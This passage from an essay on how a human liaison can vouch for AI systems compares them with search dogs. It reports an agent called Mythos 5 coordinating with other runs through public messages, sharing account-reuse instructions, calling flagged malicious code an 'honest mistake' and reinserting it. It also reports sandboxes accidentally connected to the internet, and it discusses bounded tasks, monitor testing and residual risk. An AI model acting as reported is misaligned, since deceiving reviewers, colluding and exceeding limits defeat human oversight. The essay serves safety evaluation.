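But the mistake is fairly easy to find once someone suspects it. The dog has one task, and it either responds to a sample or doesn't. Researchers can list the ways the two sets of samples differ, such as age, container and storage, and remove the differences one by one. If the dog's score falls to chance when all the samples have been frozen, they have found the problem.

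Nobody could have written a comparable list for Mythos 5, because its task had many steps and the open internet gave it far more ways to pursue the goal than its testers had considered. It followed one plan over many steps and adapted when people resisted. One run left public messages offering to work with other runs on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later runs found and used them. A dog that learns to sit just to get its reward can't pass that on to other dogs.

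A dog also can't defend its mistakes, so a handler who doubts it has to weigh only its behaviour and record. A liaison who doubts a language model may have to resist its arguments as well, and those arguments may draw on more knowledge of the subject than the liaison has. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer found problems in the code, Mythos 5 described them as an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious part again.

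A liaison's familiarity with a system is less useful the more freedom the system has. Months of watching a dog search roads are good evidence of how it will search the next one. Watching an AI agent solve problems for just as long is weaker evidence of what it will do when it can't solve one by permitted means.

### Vouching for a bounded task

A liaison could avoid much of this difficulty by promising only that a system does one job well and has no means of doing anything else, rather than promising that it has good values.

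A language model could read maintenance logs for a squadron's drones and pick out the aircraft that need inspection. If it works on copies of the logs, on a computer with no network connection, and can return only aircraft numbers from a fixed list, it is in roughly the position of a search dog. It might still miss a cracked rotor, but it can't email a supplier or persuade a mechanic that the rotor is fine.

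The liaison would still need a blind test of how well the model picks out faulty aircraft. The promise about limits needs different evidence, and the 2026 incidents suggest what it should include.

Someone has to test the limits directly, assuming that the model will try to get past them, because a written description can be wrong. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". In September 2026, Anthropic described four other incidents in which its staff or partners had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A liaison who repeated the written description would have vouched for a barrier that did not exist. An engineer should try to reach the internet from the squadron's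 computer, and try again after every change to it.

The test should also include jobs that the model can't complete within the rules, because similarly faulty instructions preceded some of Mythos 5's worst behaviour. For example, a log might be missing the pages for one drone. The model should report the gap, so the output list needs a "cannot tell" entry. The examiner can then count how often the model uses that entry and how often it guesses. AISI now plans to check that each challenge has a permitted solution, and a unit should do the same for the jobs it sets.

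A system with wider access also needs a monitor that can stop it. AISI noticed the July attack through general security monitoring and is now adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen. An examiner could test such a monitor by staging, for example, 20 harmless violations. Even if the monitor caught all 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would extend down to 83%, so a liaison could not honestly call it foolproof.

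Even good safeguards leave some risk when a system does many jobs. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 1% of jobs and the safeguards stop 95% of those attempts. One job in 2,000 then ends in a violation, which gives a 39% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 jobs. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the model can reach. It may be acceptable for the drone logs, where the worst result is a bad list that a mechanic can check, but it would not be for a system that can fire a weapon.

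The evidence that bounded vouching works is still indirect. In July, a careful maintainer and a member of the public who inspected the suspicious code in an isolated environment helped prevent harm, but UK AISI admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Technical limits would have been more dependable, and UK AISI had the means to impose them.

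It had left internet access on because the models needed tools, and other organisations will have equally good reasons to loosen their limits. The squadron may soon want its model to order spare parts as well as list faulty aircraft. The model would then need access to a supplier's website and permission to spend money. The liaison's evidence about a computer with no internet connection would be out of date, even though the model had not changed.
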